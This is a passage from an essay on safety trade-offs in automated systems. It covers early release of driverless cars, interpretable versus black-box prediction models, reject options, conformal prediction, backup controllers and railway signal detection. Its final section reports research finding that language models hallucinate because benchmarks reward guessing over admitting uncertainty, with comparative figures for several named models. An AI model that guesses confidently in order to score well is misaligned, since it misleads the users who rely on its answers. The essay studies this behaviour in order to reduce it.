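Driving raises the same issue. While developers make a driverless car safer, people continue to die in crashes that the existing version might have prevented. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves estimated the number of such deaths in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. They compared releasing driverless cars to consumers once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

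Their method is simple at heart. If the total distance people drive stays the same, the lives saved in a year are roughly

D × a × s,

where D is the number of deaths expected without driverless cars, a is the share of miles those cars drive, and s is the fraction by which they are safer than people. Human driving killed about 37,000 Americans in 2016. Cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles would save 37 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save more than 26,000.

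The full model also lets users vary the growth in travel, improvements in ordinary cars, the effect of driverless cars on how much people drive, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have. In the documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt driverless cars or how fast those cars will improve. Users supply those figures as hypotheses.

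Kalra and Groves simulated 500 possible futures. Releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting for safer ones, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to RAND's announcement, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

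| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference comes from the period when the cars are only 10% safer. If they are released early, they are about 90% safer by 2035, and they save most of the lives after that, when they are both common and very safe. Early release saves more lives because the cars reach this stage sooner.

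The case for releasing self-driving cars early depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that people take decades to replace their cars no matter when sales begin, so a late start delays the whole transition. The second is that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving, so wide release is the fastest way to make them safe. Kalra and Groves found that waiting led to few additional deaths only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

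These forecasts date from 2017, but consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reported in December 2025 that companies mostly run commercial fleets confined to particular areas. Waymo, the robotaxi company that employs Scanlon and his co-authors, reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, or about 0.002% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This does not show that deaths fell by as much, and the cars gained some of their experience in public service. Still, a large improvement seems to have come long before widespread use, which Kalra and Groves had thought unlikely. The result weakens their argument for releasing barely better cars to everyone, but not the argument that slow adoption of much safer cars leads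 to more deaths.

### Knowing that a car is 10% safer

The RAND comparison assumes a level of safety for the cars at release. A regulator would have to establish that level, and Kalra admitted in TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety".

Her earlier work with Paddock shows how hard this is. Their formula implies that testers would need about 51 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate. If the cars were 75% safer than people, testers could show that they were better in roughly 600 million miles. The permissive threshold is therefore much harder to check, and a regulator who applies it may approve some cars that are more dangerous than human drivers.

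Supporters of early release can answer that a mistake does limited damage while the fleet is small. Suppose cars that regulators believe to be 10% safer are actually 10% more dangerous, and they drive 1% of American miles. They would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. At about 33 billion miles a year, officials could detect the problem in about two years, after roughly 75 extra deaths. That is a serious harm, but small compared with the number of lives early release might save. The calculation assumes that companies report their data fully and don't change the cars or the areas they serve during that time. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about death rates.

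The choice of which human drivers to compare against can also create or hide a 10% difference. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. A new robotaxi on quiet city streets in good weather has an easier task than the average American driver, whose car is about 12 years old and who also has to handle snow and dangerous rural roads.

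Anyone who wants the best average outcome has to compare a new system with the best available alternative as well as with current practice. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet of driverless cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer drives slightly worse than a person would in the same car. Human drivers with automatic braking would therefore have even fewer deaths than the fleet. The example is hypothetical, but Koopman and Widen also cite an analysis in which early users of a driver-supervised automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

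Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that claims about lives saved steer public debate away from other ways of making roads safer. RAND's model can include improvements in ordinary cars, but it compares release dates for driverless cars, not other uses of the same money and political effort. Safer cars could also lead people to drive more, which could cancel the benefit. If cars become 10% safer per mile but people travel more than about 11% further as a result, total deaths rise.

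### When a crash sets the technology back

The other large assumption is that early crashes do not turn the public against the cars. RAND's researchers recognised this danger from the start. Groves told TTNews that if people were unprepared for the first deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra said that a backlash could lead to the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), also ends by favouring a middle ground, which is more cautious than its main results suggest.

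Judging roughly from the two scenarios, fear of a backlash justifies waiting only if the backlash is both likely and very long-lasting, or if it leaves people permanently less willing to use the cars. A 20-year freeze right after release in 2020 would end in 2040, when the cars are released in the late-release scenario. If the cars kept improving during the freeze and people then bought them just as readily, early release would save about as many lives as waiting. If a backlash instead kept early release from saving any lives until 2070, early release would still save more lives in expectation as long as the chance of such a backlash was below about 47%.

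So far, crashes have not stopped the whole industry, and robotaxi services continue to spread. Autonomous Vehicle International describes the two most damaging cases: a death caused by an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and a pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, after which Cruise mishandled its internal data. Opposition remains strong in some places, and Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) lists efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and the District of Columbia. Crashes are only part of the reason, since Koopman notes that worries about jobs now add to the resistance.

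### Fewer deaths, but different ones

Some critics would object even if the forecast of total deaths were correct, because they also care about who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a change that reduces deaths overall but kills more cyclists, which society might reject. The timing of release also affects who bears the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers could save more lives in the end, if experience on the road improved them quickly enough. Koopman and Widen object that people on the road today would then face extra danger for the sake of future travellers, who might never receive the benefit.

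A strict defender of averages would accept such a trade if the numbers were reliable. Airbags offer some support for this view. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags caused 320 deaths in the United States up to 2009, and that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017. Early designs were dangerous for some occupants, and engineers used evidence from real crashes to improve them. Waiting for a harmless airbag would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

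Koopman would set several minimum requirements instead of adding up all harms into one total. Driverless cars should do no worse than comparable human drivers on average, should not substantially raise the danger to any identifiable group, and should obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to. Once a car meets every requirement, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. RAND also rejects waiting for near-perfection, but Koopman would give up some average safety to prevent certain patterns of harm. He accepts that this may save somewhat fewer lives at first than a policy based only on the total.

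Doctors have recently revived the argument about delay, using crash records instead of forecasts. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that American road deaths amount to a planeload of people every day. In May 2026, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, urging governments to remove unwarranted barriers to driverless cars. Axios reports that the letter's safety data come from a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own employees. The signatories also want federal rules requiring every company to report comparable data, because without them nobody can tell which other companies' cars are safer than human drivers.

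## The case that simple models lose little or no accuracy

London's objection to simpler models applies only where they are less accurate. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for most decisions based on tables of records with unpredictable outcomes, a model small enough to fit on a sheet of paper predicts about as well as a black box. If she is right, people who put assurance first and people who want the best average outcome should usually choose the same model.

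The statistician Leo Breiman took the opposite view in 2001. He thought that accurate models generally had to be complicated, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In the same article, he observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that presents four different views of one murder, and Rudin now uses it to argue against him.

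### The Rashomon set

The *Rashomon set* contains every model in a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, define it as all models h for which

ℓ(h) ≤ (1 + ε) ℓ(h\*),

where ℓ is the share of cases a model gets wrong, h\* is the best model in the class and ε is the margin. If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and the margin is 10%, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 33%. The class can be as narrow as small decision trees or wide enough to include neural networks. Rudin's argument is that in a wide class the set is often so large that some of its members are simple.

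The argument starts from noise, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two people with identical credit records may borrow the same sum, and only one of them repays it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trace the effects of noise in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's score depend more on luck. A rule with a true accuracy of 70% will usually score anywhere from 67% to 73% on a sample of 1,000 people, while a rule that is always right scores 100% on every sample.
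2. Scores on the training data therefore become a poorer guide to scores on new cases, and a flexible model can more easily fit accidents of the sample.
3. Analysts notice the problem when they test on data they held back, so they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best score.

A small calculation shows how noise lets simple models into the set. Suppose a complicated rule makes the best possible prediction in every case, but the outcome contradicts it with probability η. A simple rule disagrees with the complicated one on a share d of cases, and wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The complicated rule then has an error rate of η, and the simple rule has an error rate of

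η + d(1 − 2η).

With a margin of 10%, the simple rule belongs to the Rashomon set if d is at most 0.1η / (1 − 2η).

| Noise (η) | Error of a simple rule that disagrees on 5% of cases | Highest error allowed in the set | Largest disagreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 14% | 11% | 1.25% |
| 30% | 32% | 33% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 41% | 44% | 20% |

Without noise, the simple rule is wrong every time it disagrees with the complicated rule, so it falls far outside the set. At 30% noise, the simple rule is inside the set because the complicated rule is often wrong too.

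A large Rashomon set could still consist entirely of complicated models. To rule this out, Rudin and her colleagues assume that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ of it. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the set then contains at least one simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it. In the example, suppose that for every complicated rule, some simple rule agrees with it on at least 95% of cases. The set is then guaranteed to contain a simple rule at 30% noise, but not at 10%.

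Much depends on that assumption, which Rudin and colleagues defend by pointing to boosted trees, a popular black box that adds up many small decision trees. Any such sum is equivalent to one deeper tree, and shallow trees can approximate deep ones. But how shallow the tree can be depends on the data, so the theory makes an accurate simple model likely without guaranteeing one. A simple model in the set can also be less accurate than the best one. At 30% noise, the simple rule in the example makes 320 mistakes per 1,000 cases and the complicated rule makes 300, and London would want a reason to accept the extra 20.

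### Credit, bail and hospital records

FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, released loan records for a 2018 competition. Entrants had to explain the outputs of black-box models, because the organisers believed that no interpretable model would be accurate on these data. Rudin and her colleagues compared several models that used 23 facts about each borrower to predict who would default.

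| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | Black box | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | Black box | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The two-layer model scores each group of related facts, such as missed payments, and then combines the scores. Its lead means little, because accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one part of the data to another. A single decision tree with only seven end points also reached about 72% accuracy.

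These models reached similar scores but relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of each borrower's risk, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18%, while the additive model's rose by only 1%. Such differences are troubling because an applicant's loan may depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Two models that are each wrong about 28% of borrowers could in principle disagree about as many as 56% of them.

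Rudin and colleagues see the variety as an opportunity, because new algorithms can list all the good models of certain simple types and experts can then choose one that fits what they know. One program displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for a well-known set of records on criminal defendants. With a list like this, the pneumonia team could have looked for an accurate model in which asthma did not lower the predicted risk.

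People in the credit industry noticed the pattern long ago. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at FICO's predecessor, Fair Isaac, described his experience in a comment on Breiman's article, and Rudin retells it. His models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all performed equally well on test data. Small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers did not improve his main scorecard. That scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier built for the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Hoadley's account is an expert's recollection without published figures, and his colleague's network was tiny by modern standards.

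Rudin had a similar experience when she began working on New York City's power grid in 2007. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The readable model also let power engineers point out problems in the data, which made later predictions more accurate.

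She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because the simple models of his day were too crude. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes a defendant's risk score by the same amount, whereas an additive model can learn a curve in which risk falls with age and then levels off. Older programs built decision trees one split at a time by rule of thumb, while newer ones search for the best small tree overall.

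For bail and parole, Rudin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simple scoring systems predicted reoffending about as well as black boxes, and they report the same for hospital readmissions and deaths. Rudin took part in many of these studies, so comparisons by other groups are valuable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The strongest interpretable model was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each input and can add a surface for selected pairs of inputs. Caruana, of the pneumonia study, helped develop the EBM.

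| Prediction task | Records | EBM (AUC) | Best single black box (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying a loan | 150,000 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on a credit card | 30,000 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Hospital readmission of patients with diabetes | 71,518 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Approval of Amazon employees' access requests | 32,769 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

In predicting readmission, the best black box correctly ranks about seven more pairs of patients per thousand. These scores come from combinations of several tuned versions of each model, which are harder to read than one version alone. A single tuned EBM scored 0.662.

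EBM did much worse than the best black box at predicting the noise made by a wing section in a stream of air, with a typical error of 1.94 decibels against 1.07. Rudin's theory can account for this, because physics determines such measurements with little randomness. The Amazon result fits the theory less well, because the best black box was clearly ahead even though nobody could predict those approvals perfectly.

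TabArena excludes tasks that call for testing on later periods or new groups, so its test cases all resemble its training cases. Under these conditions, a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death would raise a model's score. The results therefore show how much accuracy a lender or hospital loses by using a simple model on familiar data, but they don't measure any benefit from finding and fixing such a rule.

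### Large pretrained models for tables

The strongest black-box models for tabular data are now large pretrained models. Developers train each model on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then supplies labelled records from a new table, and the model predicts the outcomes for the unlabelled records without further training.

TabArena compares models using Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. A model with a 400-point lead should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. In 2025, EBM was rated 1,292 and the leader, a neural network, was rated 1,569, so the leader should have beaten EBM on about 83% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, EBM was rated 1,254 and the best pretrained model 1,957, which raises the expected share to about 98%. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a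 rating of 1,866 for another pretrained model on the same datasets.

A model can win by a tiny margin, so the size of the gap also matters. TabArena reports how far the best model's error on each dataset falls below a given model's error, averaged over all datasets. For EBM, this figure rose from 14.4% to 20.6%, partly because the best model was chosen from a larger set. In the 2025 results, the best model's error was about 2% lower than EBM's on the two credit tasks and hospital readmission, but about 45% lower on the wing section.

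Rudin's claim is therefore too strong for tabular data in general. It holds up much better for noisy records about people, which she mainly has in mind, although overall ratings do not show how much accuracy the newest models have gained on such records.

Interpretable models have improved too. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, across a collection of numerical prediction tasks. The paper also uses pretrained black boxes to find which combinations of inputs matter, then builds those combinations into an additive model, which narrows the remaining gap. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that matched the black boxes on two datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost on three others.

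### Images and language

Rudin accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate the analysis of images and language, and she does not extend her claim to every kind of data. Chance plays no part in the correct label for a photograph of a chair. The inputs in these fields are pixels and words, and a short rule about individual pixels is useless for recognising a tumour.

She and her colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, where outcomes are noisy and evidence from similar problems shows that such models perform well. They would allow exceptions when a black box is completely accurate, when nobody needs a reason for the output, or when no practical interpretable model exists.

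In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) argues that simple models in medicine need a firmer justification than seeming more elegant or closer to the truth, which is often why scientists and philosophers prefer simpler theories. He notes that the first systems to match specialists at reading medical images were all deep neural networks. He doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace such a network where it performs extremely well.

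Grote has more hope for networks with readable parts. Rudin helped to build one that compares suspicious areas in a mammogram with typical examples, which it learned partly from radiologists' markings. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote points out that nobody knew how well an unrestricted network would have done, so it was unclear how much accuracy was lost by making this one readable. He also questions whether an explanation built into a network's last layers is any more faithful than one that developers add afterwards.

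Grote gives several replies open to defenders of interpretable models. Better data and more careful choice of inputs may close the accuracy gap. Developers can use a complicated model to discover what matters and then build a simpler one. High benchmark scores also may not carry over to hospitals. For example, some networks that seemed good at detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image and the position of patients' shoulders.

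Persuaded by these replies, Grote gives interpretable models a conditional defence. He prefers a model that doctors understand and that performs consistently across settings to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. This preference assumes that interpretable models are more consistent, and he calls for more studies of their clinical benefits. He also recognises that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability rests on evidence about particular tasks, so a new black box that clearly outperforms the interpretable models on a task would refute that case for that task.

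### The effort of building and reading them

Rudin and colleagues admit that interpretable models are harder to design. Users can see the flaws in a readable model, so they are rarely satisfied with the first version. Companies may also resist publishing a model that competitors could copy. For noisy tabular data, the researchers recommend measuring the accuracy of a black box and then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. Developers who do this learn how much accuracy they would lose in their own case.

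Developers may have to try several interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two classes. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

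People may also struggle to understand a model that counts as interpretable. In 2022 experiments on two public-policy problems, researchers asked people to predict a model's output or name its most important input. Participants understood black boxes just as well as supposedly interpretable models, and extra information sometimes confused them. Whether readable models lead to better decisions is a separate question.

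EBM itself may be too complicated. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that its surfaces for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. His alternative restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. If Koike is right, EBM's small losses on credit and hospital records understate how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can check.

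Another option is to make only some decisions readable. Jabbar Zare and colleagues study hybrid models, in which short rules decide the cases they cover and a black box decides the rest. One such model for predicting reoffending classifies people aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes as unlikely to reoffend, and uses a random forest for anyone its rules do not cover. Hybrid models can preserve accuracy, but the researchers found that some demographic groups received readable decisions much less often than others. Training the models with a limit on that difference often reduced it substantially, with little effect on accuracy.

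## The case for systems that decline or hand over

Jabbar Zare and colleagues study hybrid models that divide cases between readable rules and a black box. Engineers can divide cases similarly for safety, using the strongest model when it is likely to be right and passing the other cases to a person or a simpler system. Any loss of performance is then limited to the cases passed on, whereas using a weaker model throughout would affect every case.

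### When to decline

Suppose a wrong answer costs one unit of harm and referring a case to someone else costs c units. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Answering is at least as good as referring when 1 − p ≤ c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on recognition systems analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. The cost c includes the mistakes of whoever takes the case. If a doctor misjudges 6% of referred patients and the extra work adds 0.04 units per patient, c is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1.

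With c = 0.1, the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. In a set of 1,000 cases, the model might have a 98% chance of being right on each of 800 and a 70% chance on each of the other 200.

| | Answers everything | Declines the 200 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 924 | 784 |
| Errors | 76 | 16 |
| Total cost in units | 76 | 16 + 200 × 0.1 = 36 |
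| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 92.4% | 98% |
| Accuracy if a referral counts as wrong | 92.4% | 78.4% |

Declining cuts the total cost by more than half, even though accuracy falls by 14 percentage points on a test that counts referrals as wrong answers. A rough estimate of c, the cost of a referral, is enough to show that the trade-off is only apparent, because declining the 200 cases is the best policy for any c between 0.02 and 0.3. The model should answer everything if c is above that range and refer everything if it is below. The confidence required to answer should rise with the harm an error would do.

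Accuracy on answered cases can mislead too, because a system can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, proposes two further measures for classifiers that withhold doubtful outputs. The first is the share of the original errors that the system withholds, which is 60 out of 76 in the example, or 79%. The second is the share of withheld outputs that would have been errors, which is 60 out of 200, or 30%, so the other 140 referrals were unnecessary. Withholding outputs can never increase the number of correct answers, so developers who look only at that number have no reason to withhold any.

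Engineers can spot likely errors by checking whether an input resembles the training data, comparing the answers of several models, or examining which units inside a network are active. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same group, tested nine designs on tables and images and found that they could reject most misclassifications. A design that screens inputs suited systems that can tolerate many rejections. Recovery blocks, a traditional design in which a backup version tries again when the first output fails a check, did better when accuracy was the priority.

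### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs a reliable value of p, but a model that reports 98% confidence may be right much less often. *Conformal prediction* checks the reported confidence against cases with known answers instead of relying on it directly.

For example, a developer who will tolerate errors in 5% of cases sets aside 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on. Each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label, so a high score means a poor prediction. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.62, then for each new case the system lists every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.38.

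If the model assigns two possible labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, the list contains one label and the system answers. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the list contains both labels and the system refers the case.

The list contains the true label with a probability of at least 95%. This holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 950. The argument does not require the model to be good. A poor model simply produces more lists with two labels, and its coverage falls. (Researchers in this field use "coverage" for the chance that the list contains the true label, which is a different quantity.)

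The 5% error rate applies to all cases, including those the system refers. When the system refers a case, its list contains both labels and therefore the true one, so every error falls among the answered cases. If the system answers 800 cases out of 1,000 and makes 50 errors, its error rate on those answers is 6.25%. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) correct earlier analyses of this error rate and plot how errors fall as rejections rise, so that users can choose an acceptable balance.

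A system can also meet an average target while serving one group badly. If 90% of patients belong to one group and the list contains the true label for 97% of them, it could contain the true label for only 77% of the other patients and still meet the 95% target.

### Backup controllers

A moving machine may have to hand over control within a fraction of a second, whereas a referred medical case can often wait for a doctor. Engineers can give the machine a *backup controller*, a simple, well-checked system that takes over when a complex one is about to exceed safe limits. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s.

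In this design, a complex controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the machine. The backup performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states, called recoverable states. At each check, a monitor computes every state the machine could reach by the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If all of those states are recoverable, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup.

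Suppose the warehouse robot from the safety-case example is driving towards a shelf at 3 metres per second, can accelerate by 1 metre per second every second, and has a monitor that checks it every half second. Before the next check, it could travel 1.625 metres and reach 3.5 metres per second. The backup slows it by 2 metres per second every second, so it would need another 3.06 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup once the shelf is about 4.7 metres away.

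A more cautious engineer might allow for a wet floor and brakes half as strong. The switching distance then grows to 7.75 metres. The backup takes over about three metres earlier on every approach, although the floor is almost always dry and the complex controller would usually have turned away in time. Allowances for sensor errors and slow computers add to the distance. Each allowance makes a late switch less likely, but also reduces the time that the better-performing complex controller is in use.

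Engineers gain a safety argument that doesn't depend on the complex controller. They can retrain the controller as often as they like without repeating the proof, which removes much of the difficulty with updates that Littlewood and Strigini identified. The argument still depends on the monitor, the backup and the information that reaches them.

Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* describes related designs. In one, a vision-based planner proposes manoeuvres for a driverless car, and a separate component uses other sensors to delay an unsafe manoeuvre or find another path. This design makes the component that carries out the plans more complicated, and engineers then have to assure that component. In another design, a simple instrument rules out some answers. For example, a drone can use its altimeter to reject its vision system's report of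 a bird at an altitude where Serban says no bird flies.

These checks are easiest when a machine can measure its own state, such as its speed or height, and much harder when safety depends on recognising what is nearby. If the robot's camera misses the shelf, the monitor will calculate a safe distance to the wrong object. Alur and colleagues point out that a monitor usually has no access to the correct answer while the system is running. Their example is aircraft autopilots guided by camera images, where perception and control are so intertwined that regulators would need new methods of certification.

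### Trains and cars

Railways are a good place to try these methods. Trains on main lines can receive signals in the cab, but equipping every line would be too expensive, so drivers on secondary lines still read lights beside the track. Software that reads the lights could help them if it rarely mistakes red for green.

Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022), in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, examined one example from railways and one from the car industry. In both, machine learning fell far short of the safety objectives. They also questioned how much five remedies could help: using several different models, monitoring, letting a classifier reject cases, conformal prediction, and combining results over time.

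Combining results from successive images can reduce errors, but it helps less when the errors have a common cause. If a system misreads a light in one image out of 100 and the errors are independent, it will misread three images in a row only once in a million times. But low sun or dirt on the lens can affect all the images in an approach. If such conditions make the system misread every image in one approach out of 1,000, extra images cannot bring the error rate per approach below one in 1,000.

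Rejection faces a similar limit. To reduce errors a thousandfold, a system must catch 999 of every 1,000. The worked example above removed 79% of errors, which is less than a fivefold reduction. Khokhar and colleagues say that their designs can reject most misclassifications. That is a useful improvement, but it could still leave a classifier's failure rate far above what safety engineers expect of critical systems.

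Conformal methods are also harder to apply when a system must find a signal in an image, mark its position and identify its colour, because each step can fail. Andéol and Masséna (2025) note in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* that earlier methods often covered only the position, and sometimes only the identification. For railway signals, they use a method designed to cover all three steps.

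The safety-software company CLEARSY extends the backup-controller approach in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026). A learned model examines images and proposes, for example, that the track is clear. An independent controller then checks the proposal against fixed rules about the path's shape, the distance between the rails, and whether they run parallel. CLEARSY rests the whole safety argument on this controller, so nobody has to justify the learned model. The approach is attractive where an answer is much easier to check than to find. However, CLEARSY is describing its own method, and the method works only if the rules catch every dangerous proposal.

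### Language models that guess

A language model can decline to answer by saying that it does not know. Many models instead produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers encourage this by training and testing models in ways that reward guessing.

The problem starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday does not. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study, uses a simplified mathematical model to predict that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained language model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training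 could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the original study, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

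| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Under Chow's assumptions, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the average penalty per question is 0.26 + 0.52c for the newer model and 0.75 + 0.01c for o4-mini. The newer model is therefore better unless declining is at least 96% as bad as giving a wrong answer.

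GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini in ordinary use because it held back guesses, a few of which would have been right. The two models differ in other ways, but a further test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) makes it unlikely that GPT-5-mini, the newer model, simply knows less. Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

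The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. The last column of the table shows scores with a point subtracted for every wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Average score with a one-point penalty, without and with the check |
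|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.07, 0.14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the penalised score for every model. A company would therefore adopt it if it competed on the penalised score, but not if it competed on accuracy.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

The 2026 article examined ten tests from popular leaderboards. Only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty, and its scoring could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. SimpleQA counts declined questions separately, but developers often quote only its accuracy figure. Kalai and colleagues conclude that extra tests for hallucination will achieve little unless the main tests change too.

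They propose stating the scoring in the question itself. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering, so it should answer when

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

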